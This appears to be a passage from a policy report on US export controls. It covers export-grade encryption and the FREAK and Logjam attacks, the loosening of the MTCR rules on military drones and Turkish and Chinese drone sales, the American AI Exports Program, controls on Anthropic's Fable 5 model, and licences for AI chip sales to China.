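The larger gap concerns intelligence. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) notes that its count excludes interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The count also excludes the NSA's interception abroad, which the export controls existed to protect. If the NSA can no longer read a foreign ministry's messages, the public figures will not show it. Diffie and Landau argue that intelligence agencies gain more against terrorists from tracing who contacts whom than from reading messages, and encryption usually leaves that information exposed. They had no public figures for the loss of foreign intelligence either.

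### Weak encryption that outlived the controls

The old controls also did damage that appeared only after they ended. In the 1990s, software makers built a weak "export" setting into web browsers and servers, alongside a strong one for American users. A browser and a server agree on a setting at the start of each secure connection. Nobody needed the export setting after 2000, but many programs kept it because removing it might have cut off old customers.

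In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker has to control part of the connection, for instance through a public Wi-Fi network. When the browser requests strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to one for the export setting, and the server replies with a 512-bit public key. The browser should reject this key because it did not request export encryption, but a bug made several major browsers accept it. The attacker could factor the key in several hours for about $100 of rented computing. Because many servers reused the same key for long periods, one calculation could expose many users.

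A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It targeted the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a key and exploited a flaw in the connection rules, so even correctly written browsers were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After about a week of preparatory calculation on that number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. They estimated that around 7 percent of the million most popular websites could be attacked this way.

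There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack, and browser makers soon released fixes. Software companies share the blame for keeping an obsolete setting for 15 years, but they had added it to satisfy export rules. The setting also put Americans at risk, including users who had always been entitled to strong encryption.

Under the approval formula, diversion does harm and refusal loses only a sale. Encryption does not fit this formula, because a stronger product also protects its users against theft and spying, and refusing to approve it leaves them exposed. Officials in 1999 wanted strong encryption to spread to businesses and private users, and they accepted that criminals would get it as well. By the government's earlier standard, this was proliferation on a huge scale, but it did not result from a lapse in oversight, and many of the people who got the technology were those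 the new policy was meant to protect.

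## Armed drones and the loosening of the missile export rules

The State Department kept control of military drone exports, while control of satellite and encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department. But presidents changed how the State Department applied an international agreement on missiles. From 2018 the White House also expected the department to help American drone makers sell abroad, so the office that screened drone exports had to promote them too, though its statute had not changed.

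### Why a large drone counts as a missile

In 1987 the United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It later expanded to cover missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons, and it now has 35 members. The members agree on a list of goods and on export guidelines, but the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". The United States imposed the 1993 sanctions that affected satellite exports because China had passed goods on this list to Pakistan.

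The strictest controls apply to Category I, which covers rockets and pilotless aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their main parts. A crude early nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. Members apply "a strong presumption to deny" to these items, whatever their intended use. Members may export them only "on rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances, and may not export the factories that make them at all. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load, and members have more freedom to approve those.

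A cruise missile is a pilotless aircraft that crashes into its target. Someone could, in principle, use a large drone the same way by putting a warhead in it. The members therefore defined Category I by what an aircraft can do, and the MTCR explicitly includes reconnaissance drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kilograms, is far over the limit even when it carries only cameras. An F-16 fighter can carry several times as much, and some F-16s are equipped for nuclear bombs, but the guidelines exclude aircraft with pilots.

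Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that many drones technically meet this definition without posing the nuclear threat that prompted it. (UAS stands for unmanned aerial systems, or drones.) Others have warned for at least 25 years that hostile states could turn drones into cruise missiles or use them to spread chemical agents. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that RAND, a research organisation, played down the conversion risk in 2014 and 2018, and that it is unclear whether any country is trying to convert drones this way.

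The presumption also restricted a weapon that governments mostly use to watch and kill individuals or small groups. None of the six factors governments are meant to weigh under the guidelines concerns human rights or civilian deaths. Exporting more Reapers might therefore add little to the nuclear danger but still spread a dangerous capability.

### How American policy changed

| Date | Change | Who screens | Who promotes |
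|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | State publishes standards for drone exports and keeps the presumption of denial | State and Defense; Commerce for civil drones | No department gets a new duty |
| April 2018 | Companies may sell armed drones directly to foreign governments | As before | White House trade office and State |
| July 2020 | State stops applying the presumption to selected drones slower than 800 km/h | As before | State |
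| June 2025 | President orders easier exports of civil drones | Commerce, consulting State, Defense and Energy | Commerce, Defense and government lenders |
| September 2025 | State reviews large military drones as it reviews fighter jets | State and Defense | State |

Before 2015 the rules were secret, and so were many refusals. According to the Arms Control Association's *Exercising Restraint?*, the public learned that Washington had refused to sell drones to Jordan, an ally, only when a member of Congress released a letter about it. The full 2015 policy stayed classified, but the State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) summarised it. Buyers had to promise to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Washington could also require a sale to go through the Foreign Military Sales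 programme, in which the Defense Department sells to the foreign government. The summary mentioned the health of American industry once, near the end.

By April 2018, trade had become a leading argument for easing drone exports. Peter Navarro, who ran the White House trade and manufacturing office, opened the State Department's *Briefing on Updated Conventional Arms Transfer Policy and Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). He promised jobs and export revenue, and complained that China was selling copies of American drones in the Middle East. Tina Kaidanow, a senior official in the State Department bureau that licenses arms exports, said the government had to do better at "strategic advocacy" for its companies, which could include finding ways to help buyers pay for more expensive American products. Asked how many jobs and how much revenue the policy would bring, Navarro said any figure would be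 speculation.

The policy let companies negotiate sales of armed drones directly with foreign governments, under a State Department licence. Officials also stopped treating unarmed drones with laser designators, which mark targets for weapons fired from elsewhere, as armed. Kaidanow insisted that the presumption of denial still applied because it came from the regime, not from any one administration.

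The administration was already trying to change the regime itself. From 2017 it proposed moving slower drones into Category II, but changes require consensus and the members would not agree. In July 2020 the White House announced that the United States would act alone and consider the presumption of denial overcome for a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometres an hour.

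Faster aircraft give defenders less warning. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers 300 kilometres in 22.5 minutes, while a Reaper, which cruises at about 370 km/h, needs nearly 50. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 km/h, so the 800 km/h limit separates it from the Reaper fairly well. The limit is less useful against chemical or biological attacks, because slow aircraft can also spread those agents.

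The State Department's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, which sets out the 2020 terms, kept the presumption of denial for cruise missiles and advanced combat drones, as well as the promises about lawful use. It listed five aims, starting with more trade for American companies and ending with preventing the spread of delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. The order need not reflect priority, but the policy gave the State Department, which leads the reviews, an explicit commercial aim alongside its security ones. In January 2021 BIS applied the same change to dual-use licensing, and the Biden administration kept it.

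Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could set a precedent, and that members might later want one for conventionally armed missiles because armies increasingly use those in ordinary wars too. Some now make that argument openly. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the targeted spread of American missiles and drones "part of the solution" and recommends that the United States go further.

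### One secretary with two instructions

*Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025), President Trump's executive order of June 2025, gave the Secretary of Commerce the conflicting mandates in consecutive paragraphs. The secretary was to amend export controls within 90 days to speed up sales of civil drones to friendly countries, and to make those drones a priority of the department's export promotion. The order excluded foreign adversaries and exports with a risk of diversion to weapons programmes, so it did not tell officials to skip checks.

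It also told the Secretary of Defense to support these exports through means such as loans and technical help. The Defense Department, which has usually raised the objections in the licensing system, now has a reason to want the sales it reviews. But the instruction covers only civil drones, and the lawyers and engineers who review licences may never deal with the officials who arrange loans.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the order in two steps. Its January rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), let companies export commercial drones that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence. BIS cited the broad foreign availability of such drones. Certain cargo and crop-spraying drones could go to close allies under a licence exception. In August, BIS raised the threshold for national security controls on certain drones from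 30 minutes of flight to three hours. It kept its controls on military buyers and uses.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's shared list had long controlled drones that can fly for an hour or more out of the operator's sight. With the August rule, the United States appears to have loosened a second international standard on its own. The law firm Steptoe says the rule is meant to match controls to what buyers can already get elsewhere and to help American manufacturers compete. A small drone that flies for two hours is an ordinary commercial product, but it can also find targets for artillery. Officials will no longer see many of these sales in advance, so much now depends on whether exporters recognise a military buyer.

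For military drones, the larger change came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review them as it reviews fighter jets, judging each sale case by case under the general policy on arms transfers. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department told Congress this would open new markets, and that an unnamed official told Reuters the United States would become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving that position to Turkey and China.

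News reports said the 2025 decision would allow a Saudi request for more than 100 Reapers to go ahead. But the 2020 policy had already lifted the presumption of denial for drones slower than 800 km/h, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* named the Reaper among them. The missile rule alone therefore probably did not hold up the Saudi request between 2020 and 2025. The 2025 change matters more for faster, jet-powered drones, which were still under the presumption. The Washington Institute, a think tank on the Middle East, welcomed the change but noted that nobody had said which drones the government would export or to whom.

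Each of these steps was a public decision, not a lapse in oversight, although the detailed texts of 2015 and 2018 were secret. The licensing officials who followed them were doing their jobs.

### Who has bought American drones

The Congressional Research Service lists France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom as buyers of American Category I drones. Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea have also received Reapers or the larger Global Hawk. All seven belong to the MTCR, so for years the presumption of denial meant in practice that only members could buy.

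In 2020 the State Department began to approve sales to countries outside the regime. That November it told Congress that it planned to sell up to 18 armed MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, to the United Arab Emirates and four to Taiwan. It approved eight for Qatar in March 2025. India, a member of the regime since 2016, signed a contract for 31 in October 2024. The United States still wanted control over how buyers used the weapons. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on their purchase, which also included F-35 fighters, because they disliked the American conditions.

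Washington also still refused some friendly countries. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the United States was not giving Ukraine large drones because it feared Russia would capture the technology. Ukraine had the strongest military need of any buyer, so officials were evidently still weighing the risk of diversion against other interests.

### Did refusal send buyers to China?

Advocates of looser rules argue that refusing a sale only gave it to China. In the approval formula, they are claiming that *s*, the chance that a rival will supply a refused buyer, is close to 100%. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, adds that China used its drone sales to gain influence and intelligence and to make it harder for American allies to work with American forces.

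In *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann used yearly data on the world's countries from 1994 to 2019 to estimate how the chance of seeking or obtaining armed drones varied with a country's political system, the threats it faced and other characteristics. With the other factors taken into account, dictatorships were no more likely than democracies to get armed drones until 2010, but significantly more likely from 2011. The three attribute this change to China, which began exporting armed drones around then and sold to governments that the United States would not supply. In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, they counted about 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 of which bought from China.

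These results support both sides. The presumption of denial had applied since 1987, and before 2011, when the United States and Israel were almost the only possible suppliers, very few countries had armed drones. That suggests refusal worked while *s* was low. China's entry then raised *s* quickly. But the data record only who obtained drones, and governments keep most refused requests secret, so nobody can count how many of the 11 had asked Washington first. Myanmar and Nigeria bought Chinese drones too, and Myanmar at least would have had little chance of American approval under any policy since 2015.

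Jordan is the clearest example for advocates of looser export rules. It asked for American drones, was refused, and bought Chinese CH-4s, which were not equivalent. By 2019 it was trying to sell them. Iraq had bought the same model, and American inspectors reported that year that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit to fly.

The approval formula treats a rival's product as a perfect substitute. Suppose instead that it can do only a fraction *q* of the harm, because it breaks down or carries worse sensors. Refusal then still prevents some harm even if the rival is certain to sell, and the risk limit becomes

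p* = wB / ((1 − sq)H)

With the earlier values of 1 for the benefit and 20 for the harm, an official who weighs them equally and believes that China will certainly sell an identical drone should approve every sale. If the Chinese drone can do 60% of the harm, the limit is 1 / (0.4 × 20), or 12.5%. This is more than twice the 5% that applies when no rival exists, so foreign supply is a good reason to relax the rules somewhat, but not to abandon them. If Chinese drones improve, as they have since 2019, *q* rises and the case for refusal weakens.

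Influence over the buyer is harder to measure. The United Arab Emirates bought Chinese Wing Loong drones when it could not get armed American ones, and United Nations investigators reported that it operated them in Libya despite an arms embargo. An American seller might have been able to object, withhold parts or demand an explanation. But buyers do not always follow American conditions. Journalists found American armoured vehicles that the Emirates had passed to militias in Yemen, in breach of the terms of sale.

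### Turkey's sales

The American share of armed drone sales stayed small after the United States eased its export rules in 2018, so those rules were probably not the main reason buyers had gone elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that Turkey had made about 65 percent of the world's armed drone sales since 2018, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

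Turkey won this market as a member of the MTCR, which it joined in 1997. Its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms and therefore falls in Category II. An American drone of that size would not have faced the presumption of denial, though the 2015 policy set extra conditions for every armed drone. A TB2 costs roughly $5 million, and the General Atomics Reaper costs several times as much. General Atomics had no armed drone for sale at the Turkish price, and loosening the missile rules could not provide one. Navarro argues that the strict rules discouraged American firms from developing such a drone for export. They may have, but the size of that effect is unknown.

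Baykar, the maker of the TB2, later produced the Akinci, which carries about 1,500 kilograms and falls in Category I. Saudi Arabia signed a large contract for it in 2023. Turkey, a fellow member of the regime, was selling what the United States still hesitated to sell. The Turkish sale is a stronger argument for the American loosening than the Chinese sales are, because the regime had stopped restraining its own members.

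Turkey's exports of major weapons, of which drones are only a part, rose 122 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Its share of the world total doubled to 1.8 percent, and its main customers were Pakistan, the Emirates and Ukraine. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s share in global arms exports rises between 2021-25* (2026) put the country's defence and aerospace exports at a record $10.05 billion in 2025.

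By October 2026, SIPRI data attributed 86 percent of military drone exports to the United States and Iran, according to *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). This seems to conflict with Turkey's 65 percent, probably because the two sets of figures measure different things. The United States was not sending Ukraine its large drones, so most of its shipments must have been of smaller ones, which would count for far more in a tally of individual aircraft than in a tally of deals. Iran's Shahed-136 carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms for well over 1,000 kilometres, which puts it in Category II. The missile regime's strictest rule therefore does not cover this drone, which has done some of the most damage in Ukraine, and Iran is not a member anyway.

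China also revised its rules in October 2026, announcing that exporters would need licences for drones with certain characteristics and for some drone engines, autopilots and technology. The changes were to take effect on 18 November, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, and said it would approve applications that met the requirements. China had controlled some drone exports since 2023, and the announcement does not make clear whether the new rules are stricter overall. If China begins to refuse more buyers, American officials will have to lower their estimate of *s*.

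### Israel's separate agency

Israel tightened its export controls while China was entering the market, because a sale had angered Israel's most important ally. Israel is not an MTCR member but follows the guidelines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Until the mid-2000s, SIBAT, the defence ministry's arms sales directorate, promoted exports and also handled much of the licensing.

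In the 1990s Israel Aerospace Industries sold China the Harpy, a small drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. In 2004 China sent some of them back to Israel for what Israel described as routine maintenance. The Pentagon believed the work was an upgrade that would make the drones more dangerous to American and Taiwanese forces, and asked Israel not to return them. The Pentagon also suspended cooperation on several projects, restricted Israel's part in the F-35 programme and pressed for the defence ministry's director general, Amos Yaron, to leave. Israel had already cancelled the sale of a radar aircraft to China in 2000 under similar pressure.

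The two governments settled the dispute in August 2005, and Israel agreed to consult Washington about sensitive exports. In 2006 the defence ministry set up the Defense Export Controls Agency, separate from SIBAT. In 2007 parliament passed a new export control law that gave the foreign ministry a formal role in licensing. Both the agency and SIBAT stayed in the defence ministry, so formally Israel had gone no further than the Reagan administration, which separated licensing from trade promotion within the Commerce Department.

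The new agency had some effect. In 2017 it suspended the export permit of Aeronautics, an Israeli drone maker, for sales to Azerbaijan. Staff had complained that the company had agreed to demonstrate an attack drone by striking an Armenian army position. Prosecutors later charged the company. In 2021 the security service announced that it had investigated more than 20 Israelis for making attack drones and selling them to an unnamed Asian country without a licence. The sellers had evaded screening, so the case shows more about enforcement than about the agency's judgement.

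The agency's judgement also failed at times. Its head resigned in 2013 after the United States complained that an Israeli cooling device with missile uses had gone to China and perhaps on to Iran. The agency also licensed NSO Group's phone-hacking software, which several governments used against journalists and opponents. The ministry reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for such software from 102 to 37 in November 2021, weeks after BIS put NSO on a trade blacklist.

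Pressure from Washington preceded the agency's creation, the 2013 resignation and the shorter list, so it is hard to credit the separation itself with much of the change. Israel depends on American weapons and technology, so it can quickly lose more from a bad sale than it gains. No ally can punish the United States in this way for selling a drone to the wrong buyer.

Stricter screening has not kept Israel's arms exports down. SIPRI ranks it as the world's seventh-largest arms exporter, with 4.4 percent of the total for 2021–25, and its exports rose 56 percent from the previous five years. India and Germany were the largest customers. Demand from wars and rearmament explains much of the growth, but Israel's record does not support the claim that a separate licensing agency ruins sales.

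### Checking weapons after delivery

How the United States monitors an exported armed drone depends on how it was sold. The Defense Department monitors weapons sold government to government. For sensitive ones it can require enhanced monitoring, in which American officials count the items by serial number and inspect how the buyer stores them. The State Department monitors direct commercial sales by checking a small sample of licences. When the 2018 policy let companies sell armed drones directly, it also shifted monitoring for those sales from the Defense Department to the State Department. The 2020 policy mentions enhanced monitoring only for government-to-government sales, though it requires every buyer of armed or Category I drones to consult the United States periodically about their use.

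The Stimson Center, a security think tank, wrote in 2018 that enhanced monitoring had gone from mandatory to possible. The public texts do not quite settle whether that is right. The State Department's 2015 summary had already listed monitoring under "potential requirements", and the Stimson Center acknowledges that the government classified the full 2015 and 2018 policies.

In *Nonproliferation* (2012), an audit of drone exports, GAO found that the number of countries with military drones, most of them unarmed, had risen from about 40 in 2005 to more than 75 by 2011. State and Defense monitored similar drone technology differently depending on how the buyer had acquired it, and GAO recommended that they bring their methods into line. The audit predates all the loosening described here, so the promotion duty did not create this difference in monitoring, but moving more sales to the commercial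 route made it matter more.

The other main audits, two GAO reports from 2022 on Yemen and Central America, cover weapons in general. Both found weaknesses in how the government followed up possible misuse. State and Defense officials could not show that they had investigated whether Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had used American equipment in Yemen for unauthorised purposes. In Central America, GAO noted that the Defense Department's programme was designed to check whether the buyer still had the equipment and kept it secure, not how the buyer used it. For armed drones, the same checks could confirm that a buyer still had every aircraft and stored it securely, yet miss an unlawful strike.

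In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that American and Ukrainian staff had fallen behind on required inventories for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine. These weapons included portable missiles, night-vision equipment and some small attack drones. The inspector general attributed the delays mainly to a shortage of staff and the difficulty of counting weapons in a war zone. The review was not meant to determine whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

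## The American AI Exports Program

A month after his drone order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to promote AI as well. Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025 directed it to set up the American AI Exports Program, which markets complete packages of American AI technology abroad. The program aims to keep the United States ahead in AI and make other countries less dependent on systems from US adversaries. Commerce asked for comments in the Federal Register (2025) that October and opened applications on 1 April 2026, about five months after the order's deadline.

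The department's trade promotion arm, the International Trade Administration (ITA), runs the programme, while its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still decides licences.

### What a package contains and who may sell it

The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "full-stack" package must cover five layers:

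- hardware, such as chips, servers and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for a particular use, such as health care, farming or defence

A consortium of companies offers the package, and it must include the largest supplier in each layer. The lead company must be American, with its headquarters in the United States and no foreign parent. Other members can be foreign, but no member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", such as China, or have majority owners there.

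A consortium should show that at least 51 percent of its hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting parts, assembly and related services. This could be hard to achieve because Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Commerce can accept a package that falls short, and meeting the target doesn't guarantee selection.

Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind an AI model. But a foreign company may own an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, if a qualifying American company installs and supports it. This exception excludes models developed in countries of concern. Commerce can also let a foreign "national champion" supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country.

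### How Commerce chooses, and what it offers

The Commerce Secretary decides whether each package serves the national interest, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office. They consider whether a proposal follows the rules, advances the order's aims, deals with security risks and meets American cybersecurity standards. They use no scoring formula and can weigh these factors differently for each proposal. A proposal has a better chance if American help could sway a buyer who is also considering technology from a country of concern. Commerce sets no limit on the number of packages.

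Selected packages go on a "menu" that American officials offer to foreign governments and companies. The sellers may also get introductions and advocacy from diplomats, help seeking government credit, and priority when BIS reviews their licence applications. Commerce guarantees neither these benefits nor a licence.

The credit is modest by the industry's standards. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the two main lending agencies have about $305 billion for projects of all kinds over six years. It expects America's largest cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that the head of one lender, the Export-Import Bank, plans to spend its remaining capacity on minerals, nuclear energy and gas. Priority licensing and diplomatic help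 are probably worth more to a large company than the loans.

### Where a package meets a licence decision

Commerce selects a package before there is a sale. The consortium must list any products, destinations or uses that might raise export control issues and describe how it complies with the rules, but it does not have to name a buyer. At this stage, officials mostly screen the sellers. The risk of diversion depends largely on the buyer, whom officials examine later if the sale needs a licence.

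If diplomats interest a foreign telephone company in a package that includes advanced chips, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence, because ITA cannot approve one. BIS may move the application ahead of others, but the usual review still follows. BIS can refuse the licence, State, Defense and Energy can object and appeal, and any reviewing department can delay the decision.

The programme formally leaves screening intact. But by the time BIS reviews a package, the Commerce Secretary, who oversees BIS, will have endorsed it, and State, Defense and Energy will have advised on whether it serves the national interest. A department that supported the package may be reluctant to object to its first large sale.

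It is also unclear what priority means in practice. The call for proposals offers "prioritized review", which could mean that BIS opens the file sooner. In July 2026 the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) described the benefit as "expedited" review, which could mean that officials spend less time on each file. Opening a file sooner delays other exporters but need not reduce scrutiny, while spending less time on it could, as in the example of the officer with 40 hours.

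Commerce promises on the American AI Exports Program website that BIS will prioritise processing for selected consortia. The call for proposals does not mention BIS, and the published documents do not show whether BIS staff comment on proposals before the Secretary decides. They may well do so, because the Secretary has to consider export controls and someone in the department must advise on them.

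Promotion and screening could also overlap abroad. American trade officers will offer the program's menu to foreign buyers. In places where BIS relies on those officers for its checks, the same office could encourage a buyer to purchase chips and then vet that buyer, as happened with firearms buyers and the gun trade show. Nothing public suggests that this has happened with AI.

### The security conditions

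Commerce requires each consortium to describe its privacy and security measures and the standards they meet. Sellers must also obey export control laws, which would apply anyway. In December 2025, IFP had proposed stricter conditions for packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power. IFP based these conditions on an existing BIS scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance.

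| | Call for proposals | IFP's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | Describe privacy and cybersecurity measures | Also cover staff, buildings and the reporting of incidents |
| Use | Identify uses that may raise control issues | Certify that nobody will divert the items to military use or surveillance |
| Resale | Existing export law | Keep hardware at the approved site and tell BIS of any change of owner |
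| Inspection | Existing export law | Let BIS audit sites and see records at any time |
| High-risk destinations | No extra conditions | Stricter security and chips that can verify their location |

IFP suggested that BIS give priority to packages that met these conditions, so that faster licensing would reward better safeguards. IFP's proposal would have left small shipments mostly unrestricted. Commerce instead offers priority to the packages it selects, and security is only one factor in the selection.

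The America First Policy Institute wants both far more money for the programme and stronger security guarantees. It recommends a single licensing process for AI chips, tied to participation in the programme, with reviews that depend on how much computing power is being exported and how likely the destination is to divert it. IFP argues for safeguards partly on commercial grounds, because companies that already met strict conditions would face less disruption if the government later tightened its export controls.

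### Would buyers turn to China instead?

The main argument for the programme is that countries that do not build on American AI will build on Chinese AI. The America First Policy Institute's best example is Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which in 2025 made models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba the default on its phones. The institute concludes that more than 40 percent of African smartphone users now have Chinese AI by default. That may be too high, since many people keep a phone for years, and people with a model on their phone do not necessarily use it. But the example shows how a Chinese company can win a large market without selling any data centres.

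China is a much weaker competitor in chips. IFP cites estimates that Chinese factories made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than China needed, and puts American companies' output at about 11 million. The Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek advertise a combined hardware and software package in nearly 70 countries, but IFP calculates that selling one package to each country would take only 1,120 chips.

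The chance *s* that a rival would supply a refused buyer is therefore high for AI models that anyone can download and low for large orders of advanced chips. Chinese competition is a good reason to promote American models and applications, which seldom need a licence, but a poor reason to relax the screening of chips. IFP similarly argues that America's lead in chips lets it set the terms on which foreign countries get them. That could change if Chinese production grows quickly.

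American companies may not need much help. According to IFP, they already accounted for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

IFP recommended focusing on countries where Chinese and American companies compete, such as Brazil and Indonesia. Commerce favours such countries but lets each consortium choose its own markets. However, in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries, citing a higher risk of diversion.

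### The controls on Fable 5

In June 2026, while companies were still preparing their proposals, the administration imposed export controls on Fable 5, the newest model from the American company Anthropic. The Commerce Department, which had spent two months inviting companies to sell American models abroad, ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the model was safe to deploy. Anthropic withdrew it entirely, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*.

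A duty to promote exports evidently does not prevent a government from imposing strict controls. But the episode provides little evidence about whether licensing officials can resist pressure to approve a sale, because the administration itself chose to restrict the model. The officials were following their political leaders, as they do when a president wants a sale to go ahead. Commerce also had not yet selected any packages, so it had not endorsed Fable 5 for export.

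The controls alarmed the programme's intended beneficiaries. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that officials had abandoned the thinking behind the programme. An unnamed industry source said that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the controls might be a one-off but advised companies to plan for losing part of their package. A White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation with national security.

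In mid-June, officials and Anthropic were still negotiating, and Axios reported no solution. Lifting the controls would not have removed the customers' worry, since they had seen how quickly access could end. The power to cut off access can make an export safer for Washington but less attractive to the buyer. It is also one reason IFP prefers American-run cloud services to chip sales. A cloud provider can check who its customers are and stop serving them, while a chip seller loses control once the chips leave the country.

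American companies still seem interested. Consortia had submitted 78 proposals by the 30 June deadline, three times as many as Commerce had expected, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Many had probably done most of the work on their proposals before the controls. The number also reflects interest among sellers, while Ball and the industry sources were mainly worried about foreign buyers.

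### The first 33 packages

Commerce announced its first selections on 16 November 2026. It chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then the administration had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because it now calls AI "Super Intelligence". Under the timetable in its call for proposals, Commerce should have decided on most packages by about mid-September. Officials had warned in July that the Commerce and State Departments were short of staff for commercial diplomacy.

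One of the packages comes from the software company Salesforce. It includes data management software, a cloud service that runs on American infrastructure, and AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A buyer could use much of this without importing any advanced chips, so BIS might have little to license.

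As of early December, the programme was not known to have sped up any licence. That is unsurprising, because licence reviews take about two months on average and Commerce had named the consortia only three weeks earlier.

Commerce also promotes chip exports by negotiating directly with foreign governments. In late November it announced an agreement to allow Qatar to receive tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Agreements of that size could put more pressure on licensing officials than a list of export packages without buyers.

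The U.S. Department of Commerce already publicises the value of the deals it supports. In October 2026 its *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited ITA's Advocacy Center with deals worth more than five times those in the same period under President Biden. IFP proposes better measures for the AI programme, such as how heavily customers use the data centres and whether they renew their contracts, but none of its measures counts diverted chips. Biber's theory predicts that an agency judged this way will put more effort into sales than into screening.

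The conflict could get worse in the programme's next phase. Commerce planned to begin accepting proposals on 30 November from "on-demand" consortia, which companies form for a particular sale. Each consortium needs to supply only the layers that sale requires. Commerce could then endorse a sale to a named customer while BIS is still deciding whether that customer should get the goods.

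## Licences to sell AI chips to China

The American AI Exports Program shuts out Chinese companies, but over the same period the US government was licensing AI chips for China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell China its H200 chip, which earlier rules had kept out. Eleven days later Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to one company, Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The President had already settled the policy, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had to write a rule for it and decide on each sale.

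### From the 2022 controls to the H200

AI chips carry out huge numbers of calculations at once, which developers need to train a model (build it from data) and to run it. An online shop and a military planner can use the same chip. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and of the machines that make them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a critical history of these controls, quotes the official reasons, which were that China was using such items to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The United States acted without the Wassenaar Arrangement and extended its rules to foreign products made with American technology. BIS tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia and its American rival AMD designed weaker chips for China that stayed below the limits, including Nvidia's H20.

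In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. It relented within months, for reasons that had little to do with the chip. China had responded to Trump's new tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States then put controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear security use. According to CSIS, the two countries reached a truce in June under which China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow licensed H20 exports.

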